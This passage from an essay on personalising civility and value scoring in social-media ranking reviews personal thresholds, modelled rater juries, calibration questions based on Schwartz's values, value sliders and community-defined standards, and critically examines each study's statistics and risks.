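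Most of this evidence concerns toxicity. For the bridging attributes, Kyrychenko and colleagues examined 7,960 conversations in which 1,394 people from 74 countries rated alternative replies from 21 language models. They scored the replies with Perspective and checked which attributes went with high ratings. Reasoning and nuance counted most. A rise of 0.1 in their combined score raised the odds that a reply would get the top rating by about 11%. (The paper reports 18%, which is a tenth of the effect of moving from 0 to 1, but the effect compounds and so isn't spread evenly over that range.)

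People who thought that AI should reflect their own values gave less credit for reasoning and more for curiosity than other people did. How much credit people gave for affinity, compassion and respect hardly varied with age, gender, ethnicity or that attitude, so the study offers little reason to personalise those three. But it measured only people's preferences. Two readers may value respect equally and still disagree about which replies are respectful, and the study couldn't detect this because it used the same Perspective score for every reader of a reply.

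A personalised feed could therefore adjust two separate things: how a reader interprets a post, and how much that reader cares about each quality.

### Personal thresholds, modelled raters and juries

The simplest method keeps the classifier unchanged and gives each reader a personal threshold. Participants in the toxicity survey had said whether they would want to see each of their 20 comments. For each person, the researchers tried every threshold on Perspective's score from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the highest F1. Someone who wanted to see everything got a threshold of 1. The median was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants the best threshold was 0, which hides every comment.

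Personal thresholds gave the right answer 68% of the time on average, against 37% for the best single threshold, and 71.5% of participants did better with their own. The researchers describe this as an 86% gain in accuracy. But the 37% baseline is strangely low, because each answer was a yes or a no, and doing the opposite of the shared filter on every comment would have been right 63% of the time. The researchers had chosen the shared threshold by F1, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a comment visible, and the resulting filter hid far too much. They also don't describe testing the personal thresholds on a separate set of comments, and a threshold that fits 20 answers may do worse on the next 20.

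Thresholds for whole demographic groups helped much less. Setting one for each age group raised accuracy by 20.6%, while setting one for each political group didn't raise it. This suggests that people within a group differ a good deal, though a threshold chosen from 20 answers can also fit chance variation more easily than one chosen from thousands.

A threshold is also no use for ranking posts, because it can change which comments a reader sees but not their order. It also can't help a reader who tolerates swearing but objects to polite contempt, because Perspective scores the swearing higher wherever the threshold is set.

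Gordon and colleagues change the score itself by modelling every rater in the dataset. Their system works partly like a film recommender, which learns each viewer's taste from past ratings. It combines a language model's representation of an unlabelled comment's text with what it has learned about each rater to predict how that rater would label the comment.

The operator of a site can then choose a jury. For the tenants' angry post about mould from the previous section, the operator might ask for a jury of twelve with eight tenants and four landlords. The system draws raters at random to fill those seats, predicts each one's label and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median of the averages. It can also work out the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows how much the decision depends on who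 is on the jury.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxicity. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries the dataset would supply by default, and using them changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The system's average error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. It also predicted the average rating better (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), so modelling individuals can help even a site that wants a single score.

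With a jury, the operator explicitly chooses whose perspectives to use, and a reader gets a personal definition only if the jury is modelled on that reader. The dataset must also include raters from the groups the jury needs. Jigsaw's prosocial dataset couldn't supply a politically balanced jury on compassion because its surveyed raters included no moderates or conservatives.

### A few questions for each new reader

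Researchers model raters using comments those raters have already labelled, but they have no such labels from a new reader. Recommender systems have the same difficulty, known as the cold-start problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) address it in *Whose Values?* by asking each person a short set of well-chosen questions.

They measured which values a post expresses, using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He looked for basic values that people in all societies would recognise, and the current version lists 19, including caring, tolerance, humility, tradition, achievement and pleasure. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, have similar motives, and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, conflict. Several of the values resemble the bridging attributes, although the theory isn't about conversation.

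The researchers collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and dropped those that an outsider would struggle to understand. Another 1,079 participants then rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 sets of ratings on 5,211 posts. After training on practice posts and passing a test, each person scored every value from 0 (absent) to 6. The raters still disagreed about some values. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they split over whether it expressed humility. When a post warned of a solar storm, one rater saw care for others in sharing the news, while another saw the beauty of the northern lights.

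The personal model took five steps to build:

1. In a pilot, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value.
2. The researchers subtracted the average rating from each combination, so that only each person's departures from the average remained. Principal component analysis then found 25 patterns that accounted for 86% of the variation in those departures.
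3. For each pattern, they picked the combination that showed it most strongly and turned it into a question, such as how far a given post reflects caring. Everyone in the main study answered these 25 calibration questions.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed most, so that it predicted the consensus.
5. For each value, they trained a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees. It predicts one person's rating of a post from the fine-tuned model's output and that person's 25 answers.

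If the consensus model scores a post 3 for caring, the final model might predict 4 for a reader who rated caring generously during calibration and 1 for a reader who rated it strictly.

The researchers set aside 1,496 posts to test the predictions. For each post, they scored how closely two sources agreed in ranking the 19 values, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
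|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the consensus | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model agreed with people 66% more than they agreed with one another, and 28% more than they agreed with the consensus. All the correlations are low, partly because of how the measure treats posts that express few values, as most do. If two people each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05 even though they agree that the other 17 are absent.

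The table supports perspectivism less strongly than the headline figures suggest. Of the 0.133 gain from 0.201 to 0.334, 0.093 comes from fine-tuning, which produces one prediction for everybody. Personalising that prediction adds the remaining 0.040, an improvement of 14%. If a single shared model can agree with people so much better than they agree with each other, much of their disagreement is probably noise. Having people rate the same posts again some weeks later would show how much.

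The 14% figure may also be too favorable. The researchers held out posts but not people, so the forests had trained on other ratings by the people whose answers they predicted. If someone's set of 25 answers was distinctive, a forest could use it to identify them and learn their habits instead of rules that would work for new people.

Still, some of the differences are systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value strongly were more likely to see it in others' posts. Raters departed furthest from the consensus on caring and humility, by about 1.6 points out of 6, and personalisation adjusted the scores for those two values and dependability most. Personalisation helped men and Republicans more than others, which suggests that the consensus fitted them less well. Of the 19 values, caring is closest to compassion, so a single compassion score may misrepresent more readers than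 a single score for, say, wealth.

### Sliders for values

Readers can also say directly what they want more or less of. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Schwartz's 19 values. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The reader gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores, highest first.

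Suppose a reader gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5. A celebrity's post about visiting a children's hospital scores 4 for caring and 6 for reputation, so its total is 4 − 3 = 1. A plain thank-you to a neighbour scores 2 for caring and 0 for reputation, so its total is 2 and it ranks higher despite its lower caring score.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. A browser extension collected posts from their own X feeds, and the researchers ranked those posts by one of the participant's four most important values. Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in this order and one in X's order, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

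Recognition was 89.7% for caring but 47.1%, no better than chance, for interpersonal conformity, Schwartz's term for avoiding upsetting or harming other people. Of the 19 values, this is the closest to good manners. The 47.1% comes from only 17 comparisons, so the true rate could be much higher.

The second experiment gave 250 people the sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 of them and watch the feed change. They then tried four times to identify a feed of new posts ranked by their own settings. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more. If people who didn't recognise their feed guessed, and were right half the time, then about 45% of the single-slider choices and about 23% of the others rested on recognition. Moving still more sliders didn't lower the success rate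 much further. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and was made after the planned test found no significant trend.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think the effect of a setting is generally hard to predict with such controls, because several values can push the same post in different directions. Some participants wanted to move more sliders than the rules allowed, and some with all 19 felt overwhelmed.

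Among the 47 participants who had all the sliders, 94% chose weights that correlated positively with their questionnaire answers, though the average correlation was moderate (0.39). The resulting order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's. X's order favoured pleasure and novelty, while participants mainly raised the weights on values that concern other people's welfare, along with openness to change.

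The sliders let each reader set how much a value counts, but GPT-4o applied the same definitions for everyone, as Alexandria's classifiers do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suspect that some participants failed to recognise their feeds because they read the posts differently from the model. Combining the sliders with calibration questions would test this, and is a natural next step because the two research teams overlap.

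### Problems with private definitions

Civility is partly a rule about how people treat each other, and a rule has to be public to work. A writer can learn that a forum forbids name-calling but can't suit 500 readers who each have a private definition of respect. A private setting also leaves an insult visible to everyone else, including the target's friends and employers. Participants in the toxicity survey seem to have considered their judgements more than personal taste. In 70% of the cases where they wouldn't want to see a comment themselves, they also thought no site should allow it. However, 30% of participants would never have removed any comment from a platform.

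This objection is strongest when classifiers are used to remove abuse. It matters less when they rank acceptable comments by curiosity or compassion, because one reader's preference does little harm to the others.

A platform shouldn't always respect a lasting difference between readers. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, people who endorsed racist beliefs reliably found prejudiced posts less offensive. A model fitted to their definition would presumably rate such posts as more civil and show them more often. Kyrychenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with chatbots. People who wrote toxic prompts rated toxic replies higher than other people did, so a system that learned from those ratings could give them more toxic replies.

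Personal definitions might also lead people to filter out their opponents without meaning to. Raters tend to call a comment constructive if they agree with it. Averaging over raters with different politics cancels some of this bias, but a model fitted to one reader keeps all of that reader's bias. A reader who finds every criticism of her party disrespectful would get a respect score that filters out such criticism.

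Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a reader can turn a value up or down, for example to within some percentile of what other users see, so that nobody can mute a value completely. Epstein and colleagues suggest promoting values that people on both sides of a political divide hold. Either step would reduce the reader's control, and someone else would have to set the limit. The slider experiment is somewhat reassuring, since people mostly asked for more concern for others, but each person used the sliders in only one session and knew that researchers were watching.

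Personalisation also needs information about people. Epstein and colleagues count it as a protection that the 25 calibration questions ask about posts rather than race or religion. But the answers predict how someone perceives values, and the researchers warn that advertisers or campaigners could use such measurements to tailor persuasion. Their system and the slider system also send posts to OpenAI, although the people in a user's feed haven't agreed to share anything with the company.

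The procedure chose the 25 questions that revealed the largest differences in a pilot of 51 people, so none of them covers humility, respect or responsibility. A site that wanted personal scores for Jigsaw's attributes would need to repeat the whole procedure with its own definitions.

Most people may never touch the settings, as the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge expected. Nobody has yet reported how people use value sliders over months. If few people use them, the dispute over who chooses the default remains. A platform could instead infer each reader's definitions from clicks, which would take no effort from the reader but would bring back the engagement signals that these rankers are supposed to correct.

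### Definitions set by communities

A community's definition can be narrower than a platform's and more public than a single reader's. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that groups of users curate feeds by their shared values and publish each with a mission statement, so that outsiders can subscribe. Choosing a feed is easier than setting 19 sliders, and writers can read the mission statement. The paper acknowledges that likes and similar reactions may not be enough to steer an algorithm toward a community's values, and suggests letting members describe what they want in ordinary language.

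*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which also circulates as *Community by Design*, sets out a more complete plan. It defines a community as either a membership group, such as a union or a church, or a cluster of people with similar attitudes. Each person belongs to several communities, and each community has its own divisions. The platform would look for posts that bridge those divisions and give each side a fair share of attention. It would label a post with the communities it bridges, so that readers could tell whether a popular claim has wide support or support from only one group.

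Under this plan, a post is good for nurses if nurses on both sides of an issue, such as whether to strike, find it worthwhile. As with other rankings by approval, members' reactions set the standard. The plan is an untested design. *Towards Bridging and Governing Decentralized Communities*, an MIT dissertation, builds and tests Odessa, open-source software that communities use to govern themselves locally, with help from AI, and to meet in shared spaces.

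*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides data on whether communities differ enough to need their own definitions. It uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits on games, science, advice, politics and answering questions. Within each subreddit, it labels a comment as valued if its votes put it in the top 5%, and as not valued if they put it below the 70th percentile. It then tests how well models can tell the two apart.

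| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Inverted toxicity score | 0.45 |
| Best prompted model (GPT-4o, given the community's description and the parent comment) | 0.62 |
| Best model trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| Best models trained on one community each | 0.74 |

The inverted toxicity score did slightly worse than chance, which fits the earlier finding that the absence of insults doesn't make a comment constructive. With a plain prompt, the language models missed more than 80% of the valued comments, often because they overlooked inside jokes, casual humour and first-hand experience. Describing the community to the models didn't help much. The best prompted model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer models may do better.

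The last two rows are the most relevant to the case for local definitions, and their results are almost equal. Each local model trained on at most 4,000 comments and the shared one on about 60,000, so the local models matched it with a fifteenth of the data. This suggests that local standards do exist, though the similar results could also mean that Reddit communities mostly value the same things. Goyal and colleagues also find that features which predict approval in one type of community often count against a comment in another. However, their labels are votes from 2016 and 2017, and votes partly reflect timing.

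Communities have some of the same problems as larger and smaller units. A majority of members can set a definition that fits the minority badly, just as a platform can. Somebody has to decide who belongs, and software that groups people by their attitudes can produce very different results from the same votes, as in the example of the tenants and landlords. In the plan by Weyl and colleagues, communities can also pay for the content they value to get more weight. Weyl and colleagues propose subsidies for communities that can't afford this, but somebody has to decide which ones qualify.

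Community definitions are hardest to apply when members of different communities talk to each other. A gun owners' group and a gun control group may each have a clear, popular definition of respect, and the two definitions may conflict. When a member of one group replies to a member of the other, the platform must apply one definition, apply both, or find a third that both groups accept. Weyl and colleagues rely on overlapping memberships, since the two people may also share a town or a trade. If they share no membership, the platform has to fall back on a general definition, and this is the kind of exchange that the bridging attributes were designed for.
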